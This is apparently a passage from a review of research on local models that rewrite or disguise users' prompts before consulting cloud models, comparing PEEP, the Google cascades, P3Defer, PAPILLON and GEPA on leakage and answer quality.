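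The students were also more satisfied with Adanonymizer than with the alternatives. But Zhang and colleagues measured privacy only through ratings, which did not differ significantly between the four methods. One would also expect quick edits and satisfied users from a tool that hides less, so the study cannot show that Adanonymizer struck a better balance.

Most participants compromised between privacy and usefulness, and 15 of the 36 deliberately adjusted that balance. Five chose to hide everything in some tasks, and nobody ignored privacy altogether.

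### Written privacy profiles

A user could also state their preferences once and let the local model apply them. *Controlling What You Share* (Ramírez, Birch and Titov, 2025) calls these stated preferences a privacy profile. One example profile allows the model to mention the user's three children but not his job, his hobbies or where he lives. The pipeline follows the same three steps as PAPILLON, but the local model rewrites the request to fit the profile. If it judges that no safe rewrite would keep the meaning, it answers the request without the cloud model.

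To test this, Ramírez and colleagues built PEEP, a set of 15,282 real chatbot requests in 64 languages. A language model extracted up to 21 types of personal detail from each request. For most types, each detail had a 50% chance of being marked as one the user would allow to be shared. Another model turned the results into a written profile.

Ramírez and colleagues also trained the smaller models for this task. They ran the pipeline on the training requests and kept rewrites that led to good answers and leaked less than 30% of the protected details. A stricter limit would have left mostly easy examples, but with this limit some of the training rewrites still leaked details.

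In the table below, quality is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged at least as good as GPT-4o's answer to the original request. Leakage is the share of protected details that a language model could find in or deduce from the outgoing prompt.

| Local model | Quality, local model alone | Quality, pipeline before training | Quality, pipeline after training | Leakage before training | Leakage after training |
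|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 38.3% | 40.0% | 63.6% | 9% | 7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 38.6% | 44.5% | 62.3% | 20% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 44.3% | 52.9% | 68.0% | 8% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 60.0% | 66.6% | not trained | 12% | not trained |

For comparison, masking with Presidio leaked 39% of the protected details and reached 51% quality.

Training improved answers much more than privacy. Mistral's leakage fell sharply, but the 8B Llama's fell from 8% to 6%, which is less than the variation between training runs. Part of the quality gain came from learning to write better answers. When Ramírez and colleagues trained the 8B Llama directly on the remote model's answers, it reached 51.2%. The trained pipeline scored about 17 points above that and 24 above the untrained model.

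Before training, the pipeline also helped little by another measure. GPT-4o-mini scored answers from 1 to 4. The 8B Llama got the top score 46% of the time alone and 49% with the pipeline, while GPT-4o got it 85% of the time. With the 3B model, the pipeline raised the share of answers with the lowest score from 8% to 13%.

The trained 8B model's prompts revealed 6% of the details the user had protected and 33% of those the user had allowed, so it distinguished between the two but still left out most of what it could have sent. Leakage was highest for details that a request can reveal indirectly, such as religion (12%), habits (10%) and having children (9%). No email addresses or card numbers leaked. In one case, a user wanted to hide any mention of alcohol, and an untrained model changed "Jägermeister" to "a strong drink".

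Errors at one step could also cause errors at the next. Ramírez and colleagues examined 100 failures of the untrained 8B pipeline and found that the rewrite dropped harmless information in 33 and leaked protected details in 13. In seven, it added content from the privacy profile. One user wanted a reply to a message about loneliness and mental illness. The rewrite instead asked for advice on staying motivated as a student who plays games late at night, and the final reply was a list of study tips. Another request described something as "Portland-ish", which the local model restored as "Arizona-ish".

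The coin tosses made the test simpler than real life. Ramírez and colleagues also surveyed 43 people, nearly half of them AI researchers, and built profiles from their actual preferences. With these profiles, leakage from the trained 8B model rose to 13%, but answer quality also rose, to 73.2%. The respondents more often wanted to hide their occupation or language, which are hard to remove from a work email or a translation request.

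Small models may also apply their own norms about what to share. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* reports that Qwen2.5-7B failed to follow users' disclosure rules 51% of the time and Gemma3-4B 74%. These rates cover needless refusals as well as oversharing, so they are not comparable with PEEP's leakage rates. PEEP's results are weaker evidence. Before training, the 8B model leaked 12% of the protected details that GPT-4o-mini labelled necessary for the answer and 7% of the others, but necessary details are also harder to remove without changing the task, which may explain the gap.

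*Profile-DP* (2026) uses PEEP's sharing preferences in a system that applies differential privacy to the personal details sent with a request. The paper's disclosure tests cover only those details. A Gemini model extracts the request itself beforehand, and the tests treat it as public, so they would not count any private information left in it.

### People who never get to choose

Joan Pickering has no say in any of these tools. More than half of the requests in PEEP involve at least two people, which is unsurprising, since 53% ask for help with emails and other messages. The requests reveal an average of 4.1 details about each person other than the user, and 3.3 types of detail about the user. Some of these details are guesses, such as a gender inferred from a name, but the requests seem to reveal at least as much about other people as about the users.

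Ramírez and colleagues count other people's details as private, but the user decides whether to share them. Rescriber also leaves that choice to the user. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a student asks how she and her friend Jennie should handle a party where people will be drinking. She hides Jennie's name but keeps her alcohol allergy, because the answer depends on it. The sender of Joan's letter could keep the diagnosis for the same reason.

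Some users do protect other people's privacy. One participant in the Rescriber study had told ChatGPT that a friend, rather than an employee, had had a baby, because the matter seemed sensitive. But the sender gets the better letter while Joan bears the risk, so the sender has a reason to share more than Joan would want. Under contextual integrity, whether it is appropriate to share Joan's illness depends on the setting in which she mentioned it, and a profile of the sender's preferences contains nothing about that.

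A local model could in principle protect Joan without being asked. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence on whether small models have the judgement for this. It tested assistants, not prompt sanitisers, in simulated workplace group chats, where each assistant knew private facts about its own user and had to answer a colleague's question. Leaks in these tests revealed the user's private facts to colleagues, whereas a sanitiser's leaks would reveal Joan's to a provider.

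The table shows in what share of 562 conversations the assistant revealed something private. The strict instruction told the assistant to protect privacy, and the step-by-step check made it reason about what it was sharing.

| Model | No defence | Strict instruction | Step-by-step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, 4B to 14B | 58–69% | 51–58% | 22–40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 9% | 18% |
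| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 9% | 13% |

The strict instruction worked well for the large models but barely helped the small ones. The step-by-step check helped the small models more, but with Llama 3 8B it reduced the share of useful answers from 67% to 50%.

Ruzzetti and colleagues also tested the models with a single recipient, which is the situation a sanitiser faces and should be easier. They told the assistant that its user did not want to share sensitive information with that person. The small models still leaked in 41% to 64% of cases, compared with 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14% for GPT-5.5.

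In the group chats, most of the Llama models' leaks occurred in conversations where they also failed a simple test of who was taking part. When a user pastes in an email thread, a sanitiser likewise has to work out whose details are whose before it can protect Joan's more than the sender's.

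## Google's cascade experiments: asking about a similar problem instead

A local model has fewer details to sort through if it never sends the user's own problem. Hartmann, Tran and colleagues (2024) tested this idea at Google in *Can LLMs get help from other LLMs without revealing private information?* The local model asks the remote model for worked examples of similar problems, then uses them to solve the user's problem. This approach turned Joan Pickering's letter into one about a volunteer treasurer.

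In an ordinary cascade, a small model passes questions unchanged to a larger one. Hartmann and colleagues instead drew on Google Research's *Social learning* (2024), in which one model teaches another in plain language without revealing the private examples it holds. They reversed the roles, so that the student (the local model) holds the private data and gets help from the teacher (the remote model).

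### Three ways to ask

Many of the tests used GSM8k, a set of school maths word problems. In one, two thirds of Jana's puppies are Pomeranians, a third of the Pomeranians are girls, and there are 6 Pomeranian girls. The local model has to work out how many puppies Jana has. The table shows three ways it could ask for help. The first query comes from the study, the second is reworded from it, and the third is invented for illustration.

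| Method | What the remote model receives |
|---|---|
| Describe the problem | Division and ratios problem involving percentages. |
| Invent a new problem | Three quarters of the marbles in a bag are red and the others are blue. If 21 are red, how many are blue? |
| Replace the entities | Three quarters of Omar's kittens are Siamese. Half of the Siamese are boys. If there are 9 Siamese boys, how many kittens does Omar have? |

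Given a description, the remote model makes up problems of that type and solves them, whereas with the other two methods it solves the problems it receives. In the main tests, the local model got eight worked examples from a description in a single exchange.

The answers can't be reused, because Jana has 27 puppies and the bag holds 7 blue marbles, so the local model has to learn the method from the examples. Hartmann and colleagues also tried having the local model change the story but keep the numbers, so that it could copy the remote model's answer. This scored 9.4% on GSM8k, compared with 55.9% with worked examples, because the local model struggled to rewrite a problem without changing its answer.

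Describing a problem was the hardest of the three methods because the local model has to understand the problem first. Even the description in the table mentions percentages, which Jana's problem does not contain. When the model could not describe a problem in general terms, it used the details instead. For a problem about a florist, it asked about "the number of red roses Fred must deliver in order to appease Sandra".

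The other methods also had failures. One private problem concerned the cost of James's insurance after an accident, and the new problem was still about insurance after an accident, but for John. In another private problem, Raul had $87 and bought some comics. The local model replaced him with Olivia, who had $222 and bought 28 dogs at $15 each, a total of $420, which is more than she had.

The local model can also read several private problems together and write one set of examples for all of them. If it writes eight examples for two problems, that is four per problem, and each example can blend details from both. This only works if the device has several similar problems waiting, so it doesn't help a user with one urgent question.

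### Entity leak and mapping leak

Entity leak is the share of names, places, numbers and other private items in the original problem that also appear in the query. Gemini 1.0 Ultra identified these items, and the researchers checked a sample. They used entity leak as a stand-in for contextual integrity because it is hard to specify what is appropriate to share. They decided against differential privacy because the noise needed to protect a single prompt would also obscure the problem.

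Mapping leak measures how often a provider that has the original problem can pick out the query made from it. The provider sees 100 queries, one of which came from that problem. With help from the local model that wrote the queries, it scores how well each one follows on from the original and picks the one with the highest score. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

A query can pass the first test and fail the second because replacing names and numbers leaves the structure and style of the text intact. In one problem, the Smith family wants to fill a swimming pool. A company tells them to measure the pool's volume, multiply by 5.9 to get gallons, and pay 10 cents a gallon. The local model changed the Smiths to the Johnsons, the pool to a hot tub, and all of those numbers, but it kept the sentence order and almost the same wording, so anyone with the original could match the two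 at a glance.

The mapping test is a worst case because it gives the provider the entire original. A match therefore reveals only that this user had that text. A real provider would more often hold fragments, such as an earlier message from the same account, and would have far more than 100 queries to search. A low score does not prove that a query is safe, because a better matching method might succeed more often and the test does not measure what the query itself reveals, such as an interest in insurance after an accident.

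### What the local model gained

The local model in the table below is Gemini 1.0 Nano-2, which has about 3.5 billion parameters and can run on a phone. The remote model is Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Accuracy in the table is a percentage of Ultra's own score on GSM8k, which was 87.8%, so 55.9% means that Nano-2 got 49.1% of the problems right.

| What Nano-2 had to work with | Accuracy | Entity leak | Mapping leak |
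|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (local-only) | 11.3% | none | none |
| Eight solved problems from the dataset | 34.9% | none | none |
| Examples made from a description | 36.7% | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| Invented problems | 45.6% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Invented problems, in groups of two | 45.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Invented problems, in groups of four | 40.2% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Replaced entities | 55.9% | 1.2% | 53.8% |

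Replacing entities gave the best answers and copied few entities into the query, but a provider with the original problem could identify the matching query more than half the time. Inventing similar problems in groups of two lowered accuracy by about ten points compared with replacement, and reduced the provider's success rate to 2.9%. Compared with inventing problems without grouping, using pairs roughly halved both entity copying and successful matches without lowering accuracy.

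Much of the improvement did not require the remote model. Eight solved problems, chosen without regard to the private one, raised accuracy from 11.3% to 34.9%, and a developer could ship such examples with the app. Compared with 34.9%, describing the problem added less than two points, while inventing problems in pairs added almost eleven. Hartmann and colleagues point out that solved examples often do not exist for the task at hand, which is a fair point for an assistant that must handle unpredictable requests.

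The examples mainly reduced calculation errors, which fell from 42.8% of answers with the eight ready-made problems to 26.8% with replaced entities. Errors from using the wrong information rose slightly, from 5.3% to 6.5%, probably because Nano-2 sometimes confused its own problem with the similar ones beside it.

Gemini 1.0 Pro, a stronger local model, benefited less from asking for help. It scored 85.4% alone and 91.1% with the ready-made problems. Its score was only slightly higher with invented problems, at 91.6%, and fell to 78.6% with descriptions, which was worse than asking for no help.

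The trade-off between quality and mapping leak largely disappeared when the task was to translate English sentences into Basque. Replacement scored 91.0% of Ultra's translation quality with a mapping leak of 2.9%. Invented sentences scored 74.8% and leaked slightly more, at 3.5%. Changing "Tom bought three dozen eggs" to "Jane bought five dozen apples" leaves little to match, since many short sentences look alike. Grouping invented sentences in pairs lowered their score to 68.2%, below the 70.8% that Nano-2 scored alone.

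### Getting back a program instead of examples

Worked examples help only if the local model can follow them. In *Collaborative LLM Numerical Reasoning with Local Data Protection*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the description and rewriting methods on questions about financial documents, with Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.2 3B as local models and GPT-4o as the remote one. In every test, both methods did worse than having the local model answer seven times and taking the most common answer, which sends nothing to the remote model. With Llama on one dataset, voting reached 68.6% of GPT-4o's accuracy and rewritten examples reached 55.5%. A judge model found information from the original in 20% of the rewritten queries and half of the descriptions.

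Their own system gets a reusable program from the remote model. In one question, an airline's fuel bill is $9,896 million, or 23.6% of its operating expenses, and the task is to calculate the total.

1. A local model trained for the job changes the topic but keeps the numbers. The fuel bill becomes advertising revenue, and the operating expenses become total revenue.
2. Ordinary software changes the numbers, here to 19,470 and 35%, and keeps a table of the changes on the device.
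3. The remote model writes a short program that divides the revenue by its share of the total.
4. The device puts the real numbers into the program and runs it. The result is 9,896 ÷ 0.236, or about $41,932 million.

This is the shortcut that failed for Nano-2, except that the rewriter is now trained to preserve the calculation and the program works for any numbers. With Llama, accuracy rose to 90.1% of GPT-4o's and leakage fell to 5.9%. Both changes were necessary. Accuracy dropped to 65.0% when Llama had to read and apply the solution itself, and to 42.2% when an untrained Llama did the rewriting.

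The 5.9% figure doesn't account for the weakness that Hartmann and colleagues found, which was that sentence structure made replaced problems easy to match. Zhang, Lu and colleagues instructed their judge to ignore that structure. Their rewriter deliberately preserves it, and the software also keeps the order of the numbers and the gaps between years. A provider that held the original report could probably still recognise it from the rewritten version. *ReCast* (2026) extends the same method to charts and speech.

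Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Without Telling*, go further and change the calculation as well as the setting. In their example, a health authority has to divide scarce supplies between hospitals. Even without the hospitals' names and the quantities, the request would still suggest a medical emergency. Their system, PriCon, can turn the request into a problem about sharing computer chips between jobs, which hides the setting but not the kind of task.

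PriCon hides both by turning the problem into a search for the cheapest route through a communications network. Each stage of the route stands for a hospital, and each possible step at that stage stands for giving that hospital a certain number of units. The cost of a step is the harm from the remaining shortage. The cheapest route therefore gives the best allocation, and only the device can translate it back.

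Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks with DeepSeek-V4 Pro as the remote model. When they removed only the sensitive values, the remote model's first guess at the setting or the task was right 93–99% of the time. When PriCon hid both the setting and the task, it was right about 0% of the time. When PriCon hid only the setting, the remote model could still guess the task 31–59% of the time.

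Every method, including sending the original prompt, solved every task, so the test was too easy to reveal any loss in answer quality. The three models in the local role included GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI runs in the cloud, so a laptop model might not rewrite problems this well. PriCon also took about six or seven exchanges per task and used three to five times as many tokens as a direct request. The attacker saw only the exchange, whereas the mapping test is so severe because it also gives the attacker the original problem.

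Some questions can't be disguised and still get a useful answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about the effects of a particular medicine, where the answer depends on which medicine it is. They suggest consulting a database on the device instead.

### Deciding whether to ask

Hartmann and colleagues assumed that the local model always asks for help. A question it can answer alone need not leak anything, so deciding when to ask also protects privacy. A simple rule is to run the local model several times and ask for help only if its answers disagree too often. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this rule with their rewriter. However, the rule does not account for whether the question is private.

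*Privacy-preserved LLM Cascade via CoT-enhanced Policy Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes P3Defer, a system in which the local model first drafts an answer. A small decision-making component then chooses whether to return the draft, send the prompt unchanged to the cloud model, or send a masked version. During training, this component earns a reward that combines the quality of the final answer with a privacy score. To mask a prompt, the software compares each word with a stored list of private terms, allowing for small differences in spelling.

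The tests used Gemma-2B as the local model and Gemma-7B as the remote one. On GSM8k, P3Defer sent 66% of the questions to the remote model and got 56.0% of all answers right, compared with 27.3% for its local model alone and 52.9% for the remote model alone. It can beat the remote model because it sometimes keeps a correct local answer that the remote model would have got wrong. On a set of emails to summarise, it sent 45% to the remote model.

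P3Defer sent 20% of the private tokens in the GSM8k dataset to the remote model, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that 93% of the questions it sent were safe, meaning that they contained no private information. Only 28% of the questions in the dataset were free of such information to begin with, so the 93% must include many masked ones. The 20% figure suggests that the masking missed some private tokens.

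Zhang, Wang and colleagues prefer a stored list to having the local model rewrite the question, because they say rewriting can change its meaning. The example of Olivia's 28 dogs supports that criticism. However, only 1.2% of entities leaked into Nano-2's replacements on the same dataset. The two studies used different models and counted different things, but their figures give no reason to think a list leaks less. The list is also fixed in advance, so it will miss new private terms.

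A system can also make this decision for each sentence. Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-R1*, train a small model to send some sentences of a prompt to the remote model and keep the others on the device. The local model then combines the two sets of results. The reward for each prompt is

R = G − 5L²

G is 1 if a judge rates the final answer at least as good as the remote model's answer to the full prompt, and 0 otherwise. L is the share of private details sent. Because L is squared, each additional detail adds more to the penalty than the last. In a prompt with five private details, the penalty is 0.2 for sending one, 0.8 for two and 1.8 for three. The system therefore scores higher by revealing two details if that turns a poor answer into a good one, but not by revealing three. The formula gives every detail the same weight, so revealing a diagnosis carries the same penalty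 as revealing a first name.

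## PAPILLON: the local model writes a new request and merges the answer

Privacy-R1 sends some of the user's own sentences to the remote model. With PAPILLON, the local model writes a new request, then uses the remote model's reply to answer the user. To test PAPILLON, Siyan and colleagues built PUPA, a set of real chatbot queries with the private details marked.

### The Prompt Creator and the Information Aggregator

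Siyan and colleagues define the goal of privacy-conscious delegation as giving the best possible answer while revealing as few private details as possible to the remote model. A system may use either model or both, so a full solution would also recognise which queries the local model can answer alone.

PAPILLON handles a simpler version of the task, where every query leads to a remote call. The local model does two jobs, each with its own instructions. As the Prompt Creator, it reads the query and writes the request to the remote model. As the Information Aggregator, it reads the original query and the remote model's reply, then writes the final answer.

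In one successful case, a user wanted a cold-call script that included his name and the name of his courier company.

1. The Prompt Creator asked for a cold-call script in which the caller introduces themselves and their company. It also asked for a length of 30 seconds to a minute, which the user had not mentioned.
2. The remote model wrote a dialogue with blanks for the caller, the company and the service.
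3. The Information Aggregator filled in the user's name and company, and changed the sales pitch to one about deliveries.

The remote model saw neither name. The final script still had blanks for the user to fill in with statistics, with made-up examples such as a 25% cut in delivery times. An automatic judge rated the script at least as good as ChatGPT's original reply, which had mistaken the user for the person receiving the call.

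### Building PUPA from real conversations

PUPA's queries come from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Earlier researchers had used a GPT-4 model to sort 5,000 of these conversations by context. Siyan and colleagues kept three categories in which people tend to state private details outright: job, visa and other applications; financial and corporate information; and quoted emails and messages. They then used GPT-4o-mini to look for more examples in the rest of WildChat.

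Siyan and colleagues split the conversations into single exchanges and dropped any query that depended on earlier messages. GPT-4o-mini then replaced the private details in each remaining query with [REDACTED], and software compared the two versions to recover the removed text, which became the query's official list of private details. The researchers dropped queries with an empty list, which left 901 queries with about three details each. They used the 237 from the older annotations for testing and the 664 new ones for tuning.

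The redaction instructions mention names, companies, places, addresses and social media links. In the request for a letter to Joan Pickering, GPT-4o-mini would probably redact her name and Leeds but leave her multiple sclerosis. GPT-4o-mini also redacts some things that are not private. The *Tutorial* on tuning PAPILLON from DSPy, an open-source toolkit, prints a few queries from PUPA, including one about Coca-Cola's "Share a Coke" campaign. The list of private details for that query contains "Coca-Cola". Siyan and colleagues acknowledge that language models often redact too much, and say they plan to check the lists by hand.

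### Scoring leakage and quality

For an outgoing request q′ and a query with n listed details, leakage is

Leak(q′) = (number of listed details present in q′) ÷ n

A judge model checks the details one at a time. If the list for Joan's letter contains her name and Leeds, and the request mentions only Leeds, leakage is 1/2. A clue not on the list, such as her illness, does not affect the score.

To measure quality, the judge compares PAPILLON's answer with the reply that ChatGPT or GPT-4 gave in the original conversation. The software asks the judge whether the first answer is at least as good as the second, then asks again with the answers swapped, because language models can favour an answer for its position.

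| Is PAPILLON's answer at least as good? | Is the original at least as good? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Pass |
| Yes | Yes | Pass |
| No | No | Pass |
| No | Yes | Fail |

An answer passes if the judge says yes twice, which means a tie, or no twice, even though two noes contradict each other. A judge that tossed a coin each time would pass 75% of answers, so a score of 80% is only five percentage points above chance.

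Siyan and colleagues checked the quality judge against human raters on 50 pairs of English answers. Each pair contained an answer by Llama 3 8B and the original reply, and five or seven people rated it. The raters agreed with 17 of the judge's 26 passes (65.4%), counting ties as agreement, and with 17 of its 24 fails (70.8%).

The leakage judge did better, with most raters agreeing with its count on 43 of 50 outgoing requests. In five of the other seven, the judge reported a leak where the raters found none, so the leakage scores may be slightly too high. But the raters saw the judge's count before giving their opinion, which may have swayed them. They also worked from the official list of private details, so this check would not reveal any that the list left out.

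### Tuning the two instructions

PAPILLON's tuning leaves the local model itself unchanged and rewrites only its instructions. A program called MIPRO v2 has a language model propose new wordings for both jobs, runs the pipeline on batches of queries, and keeps the wordings that score best. Siyan and colleagues ran 200 trials for each local model, with 150 queries for training and 150 for validation. The program maximises

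(Q − L + W) ÷ 2

Q is 1 if the final answer passes the quality test and 0 if it fails. L is the leakage. W is 1 if the outgoing text is a proper prompt with no chatter before it, and 0 otherwise.

This formula lets quality make up for leakage. A well-formed request that leaks every detail but leads to a good answer scores (1 − 1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5, the same as one that leaks nothing but leads to a bad answer. W also rewards the local model for writing a request for every query, including those it could answer alone.

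For Llama 3.1 8B, the tuned Prompt Creator instructions tell the model to leave out specifics while keeping the essence of the request. The Information Aggregator's instructions changed more. They were originally little more than an order to respond to the user, but after tuning they told the model to "surprise the user with insightful perspectives that go beyond basic information". That may raise a judge's scores, but it is an odd instruction for a task like rewording an email.

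### Results by local model

All the pipelines below used GPT-4o-mini as the remote model, and the scores come from the 237 test queries.

| Local model | Quality before tuning | Quality after tuning | Leakage before tuning | Leakage after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 41.2% | 58.0% | 27.8% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 57.3% | 60.9% | 23.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 71.8% | 79.3% | 30.9% | 21.2% |
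| Llama 3.1, 8B | 71.8% | 85.5% | 17.4% | 7.5% |
| Mistral, 7B | 75.7% | 77.6% | 36.9% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small, 22B | 85.3% | 85.3% | 30.3% | 27.4% |

Tuning raised the 1B model's quality by 16.8 points and its leakage by 11.5, so its score under the formula improved. Its users would get better answers but give away two fifths of their listed details.

Mistral 7B changed in a more useful way, as its leakage fell by 25 points and its quality rose slightly. The larger Mistral-Small gave answers about as good as those of Llama 3.1 8B but leaked nearly four times as much. Siyan and colleagues found that it hid people's names more reliably than nationalities or company names. The two 8B Llamas also differed a good deal, although they started with the same quality score. A developer choosing a local model for this job would have to test it, since size is a poor guide.

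Siyan and colleagues report how well the local model answers alone for only one of the six models, Llama 3.1 8B. The other five pipelines may have answered better or worse than their local models alone.

### Delegation, redaction and staying local

The tuned pipeline scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 8B alone. GPT-4o-mini scored highest with the original query and lowest with a redacted one. With 237 queries, some of these differences could be due to chance. The table gives 95% ranges for the differences, calculated as if each set-up were a separate random sample.

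| Comparison | Difference in quality | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Original query over local-only | 6.7 points | 0.3 to 13.1 |
| Tuned pipeline over local-only | 4.0 points | −2.7 to 10.7 |
| Local-only over redacted query | 4.3 points | −3.0 to 11.6 |
| Tuned pipeline over redacted query | 8.3 points | 1.3 to 15.3 |
| Original query over redacted query | 11.0 points | 4.3 to 17.7 |

Redaction clearly made GPT-4o-mini's answers worse, and delegation probably works better than redaction. Compared with using the local model alone, it is more likely than not that delegation is better and redaction is worse, but the data do not establish either.

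These ranges are probably too wide, because every set-up answered the same queries. The strength of the evidence for the 4-point gain depends on how many verdicts changed. The pipeline passed nine or ten more queries than Llama alone. If it passed 12 that Llama had failed, and failed only two or three that Llama had passed, that would be good evidence of a real improvement. If those numbers were 25 and 15, the gain could easily be luck. The evidence becomes weak once the pipeline fails more than about seven queries that Llama had passed, but Siyan and colleagues do not report how many there were.

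The gain is even smaller after accounting for the quality judge's errors. In the human check, raters were satisfied with 65% of the answers the judge passed and up to 29% of those it failed. If the same rates applied here, a 4-point gain in the judge's scores would be a gain of about 1.4 points in human ratings. The rates come from only 50 pairs, all with a different local model.

The remote model may not account for all of the gain. Siyan and colleagues sent the same requests from Llama to four remote models.

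| Remote model | Quality with the original query | Quality in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.3% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.0% | 87.4% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was much worse than Llama at answering the original queries, yet the pipeline scored 2.3 points higher with its help than Llama did alone. GPT-3.5-turbo's drafts might have contained something useful, or the tuned instructions might have led Llama to write in a way that the judge liked. Separating these explanations would require giving Llama the tuned instructions without any remote reply, and Siyan and colleagues report no such test.

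The test queries contain about 710 listed details, so 7.5% leakage means that roughly 50 of them reached the remote model. Llama alone answered about 193 of the 237 queries acceptably, and PAPILLON added nine or ten more acceptable answers, or about one for every five details revealed. A system that could recognise the queries Llama handles well and keep them on the device could have avoided most of the leaks.

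Redaction's leakage score is zero by construction, because the list of private details consists of whatever GPT-4o-mini removed. If GPT-4o-mini overlooked a name, the name would go out with the redacted query without counting as a leak. The same gap affects every leakage score on PUPA.

PUPA may also understate what a remote model can contribute. Many of its queries are requests for emails, applications and business writing, which an 8B model handles fairly well. Harder questions leave the remote model more room to improve on the local one, but they tend to depend more on the details that the rewrite removes. When Huang and colleagues later tested PAPILLON on medical exam questions, it did worse than its local model alone.

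### When the rewrite changes the task

Rewriting the request often fails when the user wants help with a particular piece of text. In one query, the user only wanted a message to a colleague, Sandy, reworded. The message said that Uber was the cheapest and quickest way to collect some equipment. The alternative was to buy packaging, ship it out and book a courier.

The Prompt Creator instead wrote a request for cost-effective ways to ship sensitive electronics, and the remote model returned a long guide to carriers, foam inserts and insurance. The Information Aggregator turned this into a message recommending FedEx or UPS, the opposite of what the user had meant to say. Leakage was zero, but the answer failed the quality test.

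Another user pasted in a message telling Frank that somebody had agreed to a price of 1.75 instead of 2.00. This time, the Prompt Creator wrote a request for a scenario about a negotiated price, and the remote model made up two companies and a $500,000 contract. The final reply presented this scenario as something the sender had shared and described it as "quite relevant to our current situation". A user who sent that reply without reading it would have to explain the error. Again, no listed detail leaked.

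In both cases, the local model hid the private text by leaving out the task. It could have reworded Sandy's message locally or sent it to the cloud model with the names replaced. Siyan and colleagues note that the Prompt Creator often adds material conflicting with the original query, and conclude that prompting alone may not be enough.

The judge passed some answers despite similar changes. In one such case, a user wanted a formal email to go with a job application. The outgoing request instead asked for a template to follow up on an earlier application, and the final email mentioned the days or weeks since the user had applied, with the number left blank. It also praised the employer's commitment to innovation, which the user had not mentioned.

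### Cost and scope

Sending the test queries straight to GPT-4o-mini cost $0.063 in total. With PAPILLON, they cost $0.076, which is about a fifth more but a trivial difference in dollars. The rewritten requests were 194 tokens shorter on average, but the replies were 136 tokens longer, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. The figures exclude the cost of running the local model twice per query. Siyan and colleagues ran it on a data-centre graphics card with 80 GB of memory and do not report how long a user would have to wait on a laptop.

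PUPA covers only single queries with explicit identifiers. Siyan and colleagues acknowledge that medical conditions and sexual preferences are private too, but say they are harder to extract. PUPA also cannot test longer conversations, in which a provider could link several harmless-looking requests. To prevent this, a local model would have to track what it had already sent, and PAPILLON has no step for that.

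### Later tuning on PUPA

PUPA has since been used to test programs that tune prompts. One of these, *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), learns from written feedback. A language model reads the current instructions, examples of what the pipeline did with them, and the resulting quality and leakage scores, then proposes better instructions. GEPA keeps any candidate that does best on at least one query, so that instructions with an unusual strength can be improved further. An optional step combines the Prompt Creator instructions from one candidate with the Information Aggregator instructions from another.

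| Combined score on PUPA | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 80.8 | 78.6 |
| MIPRO v2 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| GEPA | 91.9 | 94.5 |
| GEPA with merging | 86.3 | 96.5 |

These are large gains, but Agrawal and colleagues report only a score that combines quality and leakage. The code in DSPy's tutorial calculates it as

(quality + 1 − leakage) ÷ 2

A score of 94.5 could therefore mean 89% quality with no leakage, or 100% quality with 11% leakage. Applying the formula to the 2024 results also changes which set-up ranks first.

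| 2024 set-up | Quality | Leakage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 81.5% | 0% | 90.8 |
| Tuned PAPILLON pipeline | 85.5% | 7.5% | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, redacted query | 77.2% | 0% | 88.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, original query | 88.2% | 100% | 44.1 |

Staying local scores higher, because delegation gained 4.0 points of quality and lost 7.5 to leakage. Someone who cares more about answers than privacy could reasonably weigh the two differently. But anyone who uses this score to show that a pipeline is worthwhile should also report the local model's score alone, which Agrawal and colleagues do not do.

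That baseline would have been especially hard to beat in the GEPA tests, which ran all the modules of each system on a single model, apparently including the remote call. If so, the remote model was no stronger than the local one and had less information to work with. The results are evidence that GEPA is good at raising the score, but they do not show that a small model benefits from consulting a larger one.

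DSPy also uses a cloud model, GPT-4.1 nano, in the local role, with GPT-4.1 mini as the remote model. The untuned pipeline scored 76.5. DSPy's *Tutorial* on reinforcement learning instead trains a model small enough for a phone, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In what the tutorial calls preliminary experiments, three hours of training on data-centre hardware raised the model's combined score from 54.6 to 60.0. A system that sent nothing and always gave a useless answer would score 50.

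The instructions that GEPA produced for GPT-4.1 Mini are long and strict. They require the local model to remove every name and exact date, generalise places and internal terms, and never repeat the user's text word for word. If a user wants a biography of a particular person, the local model should request a four-paragraph summary about "a notable individual". The reply cannot contain any facts about the right person, so the local model has to supply them itself. The remote model also cannot translate or proofread a passage that it does not receive.

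Tuning the pipeline can expose private details. The model that proposes new instructions receives examples of the pipeline's runs, including users' queries. In DSPy's version, that model is GPT-4.1, which runs in the cloud. This does little harm with PUPA, whose queries were already public, but a company that tuned a pipeline on its employees' prompts would be sending those prompts to the provider. Private details can also end up in the instructions. One set that Agrawal and colleagues print includes a person's full name, a place and the name of a computer system as examples of what to hide.

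## DelegateCI-Bench: sending only what the task needs

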